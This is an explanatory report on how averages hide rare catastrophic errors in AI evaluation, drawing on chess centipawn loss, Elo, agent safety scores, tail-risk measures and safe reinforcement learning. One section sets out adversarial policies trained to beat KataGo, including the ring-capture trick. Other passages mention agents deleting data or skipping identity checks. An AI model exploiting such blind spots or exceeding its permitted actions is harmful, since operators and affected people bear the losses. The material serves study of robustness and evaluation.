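# Average Performance and Rare Catastrophic Errors in Evaluating Game-Playing and Other AI Systems

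## Average scores, rare large errors and the scoring of chess moves

An evaluation of an AI system scores the system on many decisions or whole tasks. Most evaluations then condense the scores into an average, such as a percentage of correct answers or a rating. Averages are easy to compute and compare, but very different patterns of error can produce the same average. A system that is always slightly wrong can have the same average as one that is nearly always right but occasionally makes a disastrous error. People who would bear the consequences of such an error will want to know which kind of system they have.

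In an invented example, two systems, Steady and Erratic, each make ten decisions. A judge gives each decision a *loss*, a number that is higher for worse decisions and zero when no better option was available.

| System | Ten losses | Mean | Median | Mean of the two worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 80, 120, 100, 90, 110, 100, 120, 80, 110, 90 | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Erratic | 0, 10, 0, 450, 0, 20, 0, 10, 510, 0 | 100 | 5 | 480 |

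The *mean*, the sum of the losses divided by their number, is the same for both. The *median* is the middle value when the losses are sorted (with ten losses, halfway between the fifth and the sixth), and anyone who compared only medians would pick Erratic. A reader cannot tell from either number that two decisions account for 960 of Erratic's 1,000 points of loss. Those two decisions are its *tail*, the small share of decisions with the largest losses. The last column averages the losses in the tail alone, a kind of measure statisticians call conditional value at risk.

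Which column matters depends on the effect of the losses. If only their total matters, as in a long run of small bets, the mean is the right number and the two systems are equally good. If a system can't recover from a single loss of 450, Steady is far safer.

Real evaluations have the same structure. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten language models (programs that produce text, like the ones behind ChatGPT) play poker against one another, about 180,000 hands each. Grok 4 had the third-best average, winning 27 big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is the larger of poker's two forced bets), but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Large wins against a few opponents raised its average, and a few large losses can lower an average in the same way.

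### Putting a price on a single move

To study rare large errors, a researcher needs to measure the loss from every decision, which is impossible in most fields. When a doctor picks a treatment, for example, nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared with another. Chess is unusual because a program can work out very accurately what would have happened after a different move.

A *chess engine* searches through possible continuations and gives each position a numerical score for how good it is. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, two leading engines, in April 2026. No human or language model has a rating close to these, even allowing for differences between rating lists. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, therefore treat an engine as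 an oracle, provided it has enough time to search.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) chose chess to study individual human decisions partly because online play records each decision with the exact position the player faced, and players range from beginners to the world champion. The same data can therefore be used to calculate a player's career average and to evaluate a single move.

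Chess engines evaluate positions in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn. An advantage of 100 centipawns is usually considered worth about a pawn, and 300 about a bishop or a knight (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026, *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*). The *centipawn loss* of a move is the evaluation after the best available move minus the evaluation after the move played, both from the mover's side.

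Suppose White's best move keeps an advantage of +120, but White overlooks a threat and plays a different move that lets Black win a knight and more. The evaluation drops to −330, so the move has a centipawn loss of 450. Le Mercier and colleagues call any move that loses 400 or more a *blunder*, and they note that the cut-off is their own convention, since chess has no agreed one. If the records above are read as centipawns, Erratic's contains two blunders by this standard and Steady's contains none.

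Another convention starts from the chance of winning. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, use the conversion of Lichess, a free chess website. For an evaluation of *c* centipawns it simplifies to

win chance in % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208·*c*)).

A move is a blunder on this scale if it lowers the win chance by at least 30 percentage points, a mistake if by at least 20, and an inaccuracy if by at least 10. White's move in the example lowers the chance from 61% to 23%, or 38 points, so it is a blunder under both conventions. But the curve flattens at both ends. A player who slips from +1200 to +750 also loses 450 centipawns, yet the win chance only falls from about 99% to 94%. That move is a blunder under the first convention but not even an inaccuracy under the second, so readers need to know which convention was used to interpret a blunder rate.

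*Average centipawn loss* is the mean over many moves, and it too hides some choices. *VAM* (2026), a study that trains a language model on chess, computes the loss of a move as

loss = max(0, evaluation before − evaluation after).

The loss has a minimum of zero because the engine evaluates twice, and its second evaluation of a position is sometimes more favourable than its first, so a move could otherwise have a negative loss. *VAM* then averages the losses in two ways. The first method takes the mean within each game and then averages those means, so that every game has equal weight. The second takes the mean over all the moves pooled together. If one game has 20 moves with an average loss of 20 and another has 60 moves with an average loss of 100, the first method gives 60 and the second gives 80.

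Capping evaluations is the scoring choice that matters most for rare errors. A forced checkmate has no natural value in pawns, so *VAM* counts it as 1,000 centipawns and caps other evaluations at a fixed limit. The cap has little effect on the scores of ordinary moves, but it limits how large the worst errors can appear and how much they can raise the mean. The engine's settings also affect the figures, as Kolasani and colleagues point out, so comparisons are safest when both players have been scored with the same engine and settings.

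### What an Elo rating averages

The familiar measure of chess strength works at the level of whole games. An *Elo rating* is a number from which one can compute the expected result between two players. A win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and a player with rating *R* facing an opponent with rating *R*ₒ has the expected score

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ₒ − *R*)/400)).

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. Inverting the formula gives a rating from results. Badanin (2026) uses this method in *CHSM8*, a report on a small chess-playing model. The model plays many games against Stockfish limited to a rating of 2000, and its own rating is 2000 + 400·log₁₀(*S*/(1 − *S*)), where *S* is its average score per game. A score of 60% gives a rating of about 2070.

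An Elo rating is an average score converted to a different scale. Two players who both score 60% against opponents rated 2000 get the same rating, 2070, even if they lose in different ways. One may have lost only by drifting into slightly worse positions over forty moves, while the other may have lost only by making a single blunder in a better position. The second player would gain far more from having someone check each move for blunders.

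Ratings are also noisy. Badanin's 95% intervals are roughly ±70 points after 100 games and still ±30 after 1,000. A rating also depends on the pool of opponents used to produce it. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues fitted Elo-style ratings to games among eleven language models and set the weakest at 0, which put OpenAI's o3 at 1009 and Gemini 3 Pro at 1325. Kolasani and colleagues tested o3, on a low reasoning setting, against an engine whose levels follow chess.com ratings, and rated it at 758. The two o3 ratings are on different scales, so they do not contradict each other. Both projects also count a game as lost if the model repeatedly fails to produce a legal move, so a poor rating may reflect trouble with the rules or the output format as much as poor judgement of positions.

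### How well language models play now

The best general-purpose language models now play chess at the level of a strong club player, and a specially trained one has come close to grandmaster level. Bhaskar and colleagues had each model play 32 games against eight engines and put the results on the Lichess rating scale, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. Their own model, QUEEN, which joins a chess network to a small language model, reached 2697. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg report that the average Lichess rating in 2020 was 1525 and that one player in ten was rated above 2000.

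Bhaskar and colleagues also report a score that counts errors instead of averaging them. They define a mistake as a move that lowers the expected win rate by 10% or more, which is roughly the threshold for an inaccuracy on Lichess. The model gives its move and predicts the line of play that will follow. The *no-mistake rate* is the share of these predicted lines that contain no mistakes, and a companion figure covers only the first move. The rates below come from 1,000 ordinary positions from human games.

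| Model | Rating | First move free of mistakes | Whole line free of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 97.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 89.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 86.8% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 73.6% | 47.1% |

Gemini makes mistakes nearly four times as often as QUEEN (11% against 2.9%), although their no-mistake rates of 89% and 97% look fairly close. Over a game of forty moves, if the positions resemble the test set, Gemini would make between four and five mistakes and QUEEN roughly one. A move that just crosses the 10% threshold counts the same as one that throws away a won game, so the no-mistake rate measures how often errors exceed the threshold but not by how much.

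With only 32 games per model, the 130-point gap between Gemini and Sol may well be due to chance. An online leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, covers newer models and gives similar ratings for the top ones. In mid-November 2026 it ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first among language models at 2243, with GPT-6 Astra at 1996 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867. Carbon's rating is based on 13 games, with an interval from 2038 to 2449. The same leaderboard puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 1587, almost 500 points below Bhaskar and colleagues' estimate. The exact numbers are therefore not very reliable, but it seems safe to say that the best models play respectable amateur chess.

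A year earlier, in December 2025, Kolasani and colleagues published results for more than fifty models, most of which could not reliably beat an opponent that picked its moves at random. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, won 45% of those games on average. The others won 0.7% and lost 72% of theirs by failing to follow the instructions. The best rating against the engine was o3's 758. A few months before, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) had reported in *ChessArena* that none of 13 models beat Maia-1100, an engine built to play like a human amateur.

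Kolasani and colleagues counted blunders per move by the 30-point rule in games against the random player. GPT-4.1-mini blundered on 31.3% of its moves. o4-mini, a small reasoning model run on its medium setting, blundered on only 4.2%, but it found the engine's best move just 19.5% of the time, so most of its moves were neither best nor blunders. Such a player could raise its average a lot by choosing better ordinary moves while blundering just as often. It could also reduce its blunders somewhat while its typical move stayed mediocre.

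### Ensembles, teams and votes

One obvious remedy for a player that sometimes blunders is to consult several players. People often use the same words for two different ways of doing this.

An *ensemble* is a set of models, or several samples from one model, with a fixed rule for combining their outputs. Sampling one model repeatedly can be useful because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Each member produces its answer without access to the others' answers. For example, five models might each pick a move for the same position, and a script then plays the most popular one.

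An *agent* here is a model set up to act over several steps, and a *team* is several agents that read one another's output before making a joint decision. Le Mercier and colleagues compare one model with a team of four, in which each agent analyses a candidate move, reads the other three analyses, recommends a move and finally votes.

The fixed rule is very often a *majority vote*. Strictly, a majority is more than half of the votes, so at least three out of four. With several candidate moves, though, the votes may split two, one and one. Most systems then play the move with the most votes, which is a plurality, but their designers still call it a majority vote. Le Mercier and colleagues do the same, and break ties by the agents' second choices.

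Discussion before the vote can help, since an agent that has spotted a threat can warn the others. It also makes the four votes no longer independent, because one persuasive bad argument can sway several agents. The members of an ensemble do not communicate with each other, although models with similar training may still overlook the same threat.

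## What makes an error catastrophic

Counting catastrophic errors requires a definition, and AI researchers have not agreed on one. Pan, Hong and Xie argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) that a claim about reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence. They list the lack of a definition of failure among the field's main problems. Anyone who counts severe errors therefore has to choose a criterion. Four obvious ones are a fixed amount of loss, a low rank among the available options, a high grade on a severity scale, and irreversible harm.

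### Four lines and three awkward cases

All four criteria would probably pick out the deletion of a hospital's only patient records. They disagree about less obvious cases:

- **The won game.** A chess player is ahead by 1,500 centipawns and plays a move that cuts the lead to 1,100. The move loses 400 centipawns, but the game is still easily won.
- **The near-tie.** A player has four reasonable moves, which the engine evaluates at +30, +28, +25 and +22, and plays the one worth +22.
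- **The silent monitor.** A program that watches over patients receives readings that point to a dangerous infection and raises no alarm. The patient dies.

| Criterion | Won game | Near-tie | Silent monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 400 centipawns, or a comparable harm | Catastrophic | Harmless | Catastrophic, if the judge compares silence with the best action |
| Worst of the available options | Depends on the other moves | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
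| High grade on a severity scale | Depends on the grader | Harmless | Depends on whether the scale covers inaction |
| Irreversible harm | Harmless | Harmless | Catastrophic |

A fixed threshold on the drop in engine evaluation is easy to check, but it wrongly classes the move in the won game as catastrophic. By the Lichess formula, that move only lowers the chance of winning from 99.6% to 98.3%. The problem is the scale, since a threshold on the drop in the chance of winning would classify the move correctly.

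A move's rank among the legal moves is a worse measure of how serious an error is. A low-ranked move may lose only 8 centipawns, and the second-best move loses the game if only one of thirty legal moves avoids checkmate. The same caution applies to the tail, which is also defined by rank, because even a system that never does any harm has a worst tenth of its decisions.

Severity scales come from industries with a long history of accidents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes how aviation authorities classify failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and require catastrophic failures to be the least likely. In medicine, the NOHARM scale grades harm. Rabanser and colleagues built a scale for AI agents. A language model reads the record of a task and scores each error from 0 to 10. Wrong outputs and recoverable failures score about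 1.5 to 3, and destructive operations and data loss score 8.5 or more. The model can consider context (deleting a test table is less serious than deleting a real one), but the score then depends on the model's judgement and the wording of its instructions.

Those instructions also fail to cover some omissions. In the customer-service tests, an agent breaks the rule on destructive operations only if it carries out a cancellation, deletion or change that the customer did not want. An agent that fails to cancel a booking does not break that rule, although the grader can still record a failed task. A loss measured against the best available action does cover omissions, because doing nothing is one of the actions compared.

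Irreversibility best matches many people's intuitions about what makes an error catastrophic, but a definition also needs a condition on the size of the harm. Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes misnames a folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents and overwritten a configuration file that took engineers hours to reconstruct. Few people would treat them as interchangeable. But irreversibility alone would include sending an email with a typo, and it could exclude a day-long payment system failure that costs millions but lets every payment go through in the end.

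All four criteria concern outcomes. Pan and colleagues would also count unacceptable processes as failures, including unauthorised actions and correct answers reached through invalid reasoning. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that skips the identity check for a caller who turns out to be the real customer. The loss is zero, but the same shortcut would let in a fraudster. It seems best to count such near misses separately, because including them would make the number of catastrophic errors hard to interpret.

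### Baseline value and orthogonal value

The natural comparison for a chess move is the best available move. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that the best available course of action is the wrong comparison for an agent that acts in the wider world.

Their setting has a designer, an agent and an environment. The designer's preferences take the form of a reward *r* for each state of the environment. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on that the environment passes through, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards, with later ones counting for less:

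return = *r*(*s*₁) + γ·*r*(*s*₂) + γ²·*r*(*s*₃) + …, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1.

The agent's performance *V* is its expected return, so higher is better. The expectation averages over everything the designer is unsure about, including how the environment works and how to specify the designer's own preferences exactly. To define a catastrophe, we need to state how low *V* must be for the result to count as one.

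Theorists often compare *V* with *best-case value*, the expected return of an agent that knows everything relevant and acts perfectly. This comparison doesn't help identify catastrophes, or even harm. An agent that cures half the diseases a perfect agent would cure falls far short of the best case but still does a lot of good.

*Worst-case value* is the expected return of an equally well-informed agent that tries to make things as bad as possible. Marklund and colleagues worry instead about an agent that causes a disaster as a by-product of pursuing a goal unrelated to human wishes. They compare this to people cutting down a rainforest, which is catastrophic for the animals but arguably much better than torturing them on purpose. If the bottom of the scale is deliberate torture, the loss of the whole forest can look moderate.

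Marklund and colleagues therefore use two other reference values. *Baseline value*, written *V*∅, is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent and things continue as before. Performance below this value is detrimental. But a robot that knocks over a vase may also fall below it, so the definition needs a measure of severity too.

The measure is *orthogonal value*, written *V*⊥, which is the expected return of a random trajectory that is unrelated to the designer's preferences and follows the simplest possible probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. The world now suits people unusually well, partly because they have shaped it and partly because they evolved in it (for example, they need oxygen, which the air contains). An orthogonal trajectory has none of this fit. The drop from *V*∅ to *V*⊥ is roughly what people would lose if everything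 that makes the world suit them disappeared.

Performance is *η-catastrophic*, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

*V* ≤ *V*∅ − η·(*V*∅ − *V*⊥).

With η = 0, this includes any performance at or below the baseline, while with η = 1 the agent must have undone the whole advantage.

Marklund and colleagues calculate the threshold for catastrophic performance in a toy world, a grid of 48 by 48 squares with one attractive and one repellent square placed at random. Rewards are positive near the attractive square and negative near the repellent one. Someone who doesn't know where these squares are should expect a reward of zero anywhere, so the orthogonal value is 0. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting position, which represents past human effort, and 3.7 from the improvements people would continue to make. Performance is 0.5-catastrophic if it is 3.9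 or lower.

A bad walk through a grid is not a catastrophe, so they also consider the building game Minecraft, in a world of a billion cells. By their count, a program of only 12 symbols can fill every cell at random. The result almost certainly contains no houses or parks, so the city that a player spent years building is gone. It also almost certainly contains nothing the player detests, such as a city of giant spiders, which is why orthogonal value is well above the worst case. They argue only informally that every equally short program causes similar ruin, and they concede that someone could invent a programming language in which the ideal city has a very short description.

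Under this definition, whether the silent monitor's failure counts as detrimental depends on how the hospital uses it. If the hospital adds the program and changes nothing else, a program that never raises an alarm performs at baseline, and its silence does not count as detrimental. If the nurses stop checking the readings because they rely on the program, patients do worse than they would have without it, and performance falls below baseline. The definition seems right for deciding whether to deploy the program, but it is less suitable for judging a single decision, where a family would reasonably ask why the alarm stayed silent.

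The definition also applies to expected performance, not to individual events. In the grid world, suppose an agent earns 9 in 99 of every 100 runs and 0 in the other. Its expected return is 8.91, above the baseline of 7.8, so its performance is not catastrophic for any η. Counting catastrophic runs would require applying the inequality to each run's return.

### Splitting risk into frequency and severity

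Rabanser and colleagues keep the number of bad events apart from their size. They tested 15 language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, and analysed safety in most detail on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. *Compliance* is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule. To measure severity, they convert the grades from 0 to 10 into weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and take the highest weight in each task with a violation. The safety score is then

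safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation],

where P is the probability of a violation and E is the average severity of the tasks that have one.

In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, one agent commits minor violations in eight tasks, each with a weight of 0.25. Another agent commits severe violations in two tasks, such as deleting a database, each with a weight of 1. Multiplying frequency by severity gives 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02 for the first agent and 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 for the second, so both have a safety score of 0.98. Only the separate factors show that the second agent's violations are more severe.

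Rabanser and colleagues also compute an overall reliability score, the average of an agent's scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave safety out because they regard violations as a "tail phenomenon" and think an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%. Such an agent would have a safety score of 0.99. If its other three scores were all 0.80, including safety would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85 despite the catastrophic harm. Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

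But this solves only part of the problem, because the safety score is also a mean. Frequency times average severity equals the average severity over all tasks, counting tasks without a violation as zero. The score can therefore hide a rare disaster even before it is combined with other scores. Rabanser and colleagues also publish the number of violations at each severity level, which is more informative. The newest models had markedly fewer violations, mostly of low or moderate severity, and the most common kind was wrong charges or refunds.

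### Mean, tail and worst case

These tests cover ordinary variation and accidental faults, and Rabanser and colleagues say explicitly that they did not evaluate deliberate attacks. People often run together three quantities that this distinction separates:

- **Mean performance** is the average over the situations that arise in ordinary use.
- **The tail under ordinary use** consists of the worst few of those same situations.
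- **The worst case** is the result against an opponent who searches for situations in which the system does badly.

A large enough sample of ordinary use shows the mean and the tail of a system's performance, but it may show nothing about the worst case, because an opponent can create situations that ordinary use never produces. The clearest demonstration comes from the board game Go.

Go programs overtook people about ten years ago. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017. KataGo, the strongest program that anyone can download today, improves by playing against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's neural network to predict its replies.

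The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo when KataGo played without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a simple rule, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a second attacker against the patched program. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The second attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 *visits* per move (a measure of how far the program searches), a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. At ten million visits, it still won 72% of 50 games.

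The attacker is weak enough at Go to lose to amateurs. It wins because KataGo misjudges the ring, typically estimating its own chance of winning at 99% until shortly before the capture. Kellin Pelrine, a coauthor and Go expert, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

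KataGo had been widely used since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness during those three years of ordinary games.

### How the defences fared

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

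In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own, after another year of training. For the second, they trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of neural network KataGo uses. They trained attackers specifically against each defence. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, also reports a result for KataGo's December 2023 network with a deeper search.

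| Program | Attacker's win rate | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% | 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences made KataGo harder to attack. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round KataGo at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Still, none of the defences was enough, and almost every reliable attack was another version of the ring, which people handle easily. One exception, the "gift attack", got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

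KataGo is still extremely strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 it played three games against Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human, who received a two-stone handicap worth about 17 points (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. Shin lost the first game badly but won the series 2–1 (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). A month later Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by playing deliberately senseless moves, even after giving them nine stones (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). This suggests the weakness has survived, but a livestream remark is weak evidence about any particular version.

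A worst case is also hard to measure, because an attack may fail only because the attacker was too weak. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tests six defended agents against the same 432 attackers. The strongest 5% of attackers were largely different for each defence, so a tester who reuses an attacker that worked against another system will probably overestimate safety. The study also reports average results over the strongest share of attackers, a useful compromise between the single most damaging attacker and the average of all attackers.

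### Does a correctly priced mean suffice?

Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety should be judged by rare, extreme outcomes. A 99.9% success rate is excellent in most AI research, but the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe, which a claim of safety has to rule out. Good average performance offers little reassurance if some harms are irreversible and the largest losses are far greater than the typical ones. Navaie cites aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but only as an analogy, because AI safety lacks the accident statistics and well-defined failures needed to make such a number meaningful.

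One argument is that a mean already accounts for disasters if the losses are priced correctly, so no separate rule for rare, large losses is necessary. Suppose an agent saves a company $10 per task but has a one-in-a-million chance per task of destroying a database worth $5 million. The expected loss is $5 per task, so the agent is worth using. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss is $50 and the company should switch it off. If losing the database would bankrupt the company, the $5 million figure is too low because it leaves out all future profits.

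In principle this reply is strong, and both of the formal proposals above rely on averages.

 

In practice, the scores assigned to errors rarely reflect how severe they are. Rabanser and colleagues use weights from 0.25 to 1, so one destroyed database counts the same as four minor errors. Capping centipawn loss has a similar effect in chess. A mean of such scores gives disasters too little weight, and reporting the tail separately partly makes up for that.

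Estimates of how often errors occur can also be wrong. KataGo's expected loss from the ring attack was close to zero against ordinary opponents but almost a full game against someone who knew the attack, and changing the weight given to each error would not have revealed this. Accidents can be too rare to show up in testing. If a disaster happens once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs will miss it about 90% of the time. The mean won't reflect the disaster when that happens, but neither will a tail measure computed from the same runs.

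Even with exact measurements of each error's harm and frequency, some disagreement would remain because people have different values. A person who cares only about expected value should be indifferent between a steady small loss and a rare large one with the same mean, but many people are not, especially if the large loss would fall on someone who never agreed to the gamble.

Chess is close to the ideal case for evaluation by average performance. For a player who only wants points, any move, even a blunder, is exactly as bad as the drop in expected score it causes.

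## Measures of tail risk

Outside chess, losses rarely convert so neatly into points, and an evaluator needs numbers that describe the tail itself. The usual ones are the exceedance rate, the quantile and conditional value at risk. Suppose an engine scores twenty moves by one player, with these losses in centipawns:

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 55, 70, 90, 150, 420, 760

They add up to 1,700, so the mean is 85, although 16 of the 20 moves lost less than that.

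### Exceedance rate, quantile and CVaR

The *exceedance rate* is the share of losses above a chosen threshold *t*:

exceedance rate at *t* = (number of losses above *t*) / (number of losses).

The exceedance rate, the share of losses above a threshold, is 2/20, or 10%, at a threshold of 400 and 15% at 100. A blunder rate is an exceedance rate. Exceedance rates are easy to explain and check, but like the no-mistake rate, they don't show how far a loss exceeds the threshold. The threshold has to be chosen by judging harm.

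A *quantile* works the other way round: the evaluator fixes a share of cases, α, and looks for the loss that at most this share exceeds. People in finance call it *value at risk*, or VaR. Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, define it for a loss *L* as

VaR(α) = the smallest *q* for which P(*L* ≤ *q*) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 0.1, *q* must be at least as large as 18 of the 20 losses, so it is 150. With α = 0.05, it rises to 420. Quantiles are convenient for the chains of agents that Shabadi and Alur study, where a chain's loss is the largest loss of any agent in it. If one agent exceeds a limit in at most 4% of runs and the next in at most 6%, the chain exceeds it in at most 10%, however the two agents' failures are related. An evaluator can therefore divide α among the agents instead of testing every possible chain.

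*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the mean loss over the worst share α of cases. Formally it averages the quantiles in the tail:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) · ∫₀^α VaR(γ) dγ.

For a list of *n* losses, CVaR is the mean of the α·*n* largest. With α = 0.1, the tail of the twenty moves is the worst two, so CVaR is (760 + 420)/2 = 590. If α·*n* isn't a whole number, the smallest loss in the tail is weighted by the fractional part. With α = 0.125, the tail holds two and a half moves, and CVaR is (760 + 420 + ½·150)/2.5 = 502.

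An equivalent formula shows where the number comes from. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, use it for returns, where low values are the bad ones. Turned round for losses, it is

CVaR(α) = VaR(α) + (mean excess over VaR(α)) / α,

where a loss below VaR(α) has an excess of zero. In the example the two blunders exceed 150 by 270 and 610. Spread over all twenty moves, that is a mean excess of 44, and 150 + 44/0.1 = 590.

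If the worst move had lost 1,560 instead of 760, only two of the four figures would change:

| Measure | Worst loss 760 | Worst loss 1,560 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 85 | 125 |
| Exceedance rate at 400 | 10% | 10% |
| VaR, α = 0.1 | 150 | 150 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 590 | 990 |

CVaR is the most sensitive of the four measures to how bad the catastrophic errors are, but it is calculated from very few observations, in this case two moves.

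Shabadi and Alur, among others, also write CVaR as the mean of all losses at or above VaR. This is correct for a smooth distribution but not for a short list of losses. Here, it would count the move that lost 150 in full and give 443 instead of the correct 590.

The other is the label α, which papers define in two ways. In this report and in Shabadi and Alur's paper, α = 0.1 means the worst tenth. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses α for the share of cases *outside* the tail, so its CVaR at 0.9 is the mean over the hardest 10% of tasks. A reader who applied this report's convention to that 0.9 would average the worst 90% of cases, which for the twenty moves gives 94, barely above the mean of 85. The two conventions agree at 0.5, so readers can't tell which one a table uses if it reports only that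 level.

### Safe on average, unsafe in the tail

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost for unwanted behaviour, and most methods require only that the mean cost per episode (one complete attempt at the task) stays within a budget. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give an example with a budget of 25. A program incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within the budget, but its CVaR over the worst tenth of episodes is 100, four times the budget.

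Tetteh and Fleming then measured real training results on simulated robots. In the navigation tasks, a robot moves among hazards and is penalized for each violation. In the locomotion tasks, it runs and is penalized for each time step above a speed limit. They ran each trained program for 100 episodes, averaged the ten highest episode penalties, and called the program *tail-safe* if that average was 25 or less. The return in the table is the reward earned, which is comparable only within a task.

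| Task | Method | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 (navigation) | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 (navigation) | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | OQ-SAC | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |
| HalfCheetah (locomotion) | SAC-Lagrangian | 3255 | 308 | 597 |
| HalfCheetah (locomotion) | OQ-SAC | 2868 | 0 | 0 |

On PointGoal1, the two methods rank in opposite orders by mean and by tail. CPO was the only one of five methods to meet the budget on average, but it earned very little reward. However, the paper's title fits few of its results, because most of the navigation programs also broke the budget on average, and a reader would have rejected them from the mean costs alone.

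Tetteh and Fleming tested whether training could control the tail without ruining performance. They tried four families of stricter constraints on PointGoal1, including two that responded directly to tail costs. None of the 16 resulting programs they measured was tail-safe. As the penalties grew, the reward fell towards zero, while CVaR stayed above roughly 130 and often rose.

Results were much better on the locomotion tasks. OQ-SAC, a method that penalises the predicted tail of the cost, was tail-safe in every training run on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, it passed in four runs out of five and narrowly missed in the other, with 28.3. A variant that penalised only the predicted mean cost was also tail-safe on the two tasks where it was tested, so the emphasis on the tail wasn't essential there. Training on the tail can even make performance on the tail worse. In a simulated moon-landing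 problem, Wen and colleagues found that a method that focuses on the hardest tasks earned a mean return of 97 on the hardest tenth, compared with 186 for ordinary training on the average, though the margins of error were wide.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that whether the tail can be controlled depends on how often a program produces episodes that are both safe and productive. On HalfCheetah, every episode of OQ-SAC was safe, and returns were high. On PointButton1, a navigation task, only 7% of episodes were safe and had a high return. The suggestion is plausible, since a penalty can only shift a program towards behaviour it can produce. But the tail was controllable in all the locomotion tasks and none of the navigation tasks, so some other difference between the two groups could be responsible. Varying the number of hazards within one navigation task didn't settle the question. With a single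 training run per setting, CVaR rose from 41 with one hazard to 397 with sixteen and never came within the budget.

### When CVaR is only a rescaled mean

In the example with the budget of 25, all the cost falls in the worst tenth of episodes, so CVaR is the total cost divided by a tenth of the number of episodes. This equals the mean divided by α, or 10/0.1 = 100. The same holds whenever losses are never negative and at most a share α of cases has any loss. CVaR and the mean rank such systems identically, and with α = 0.1, a limit of 25 on CVaR is equivalent to a limit of 2.5 on the mean.

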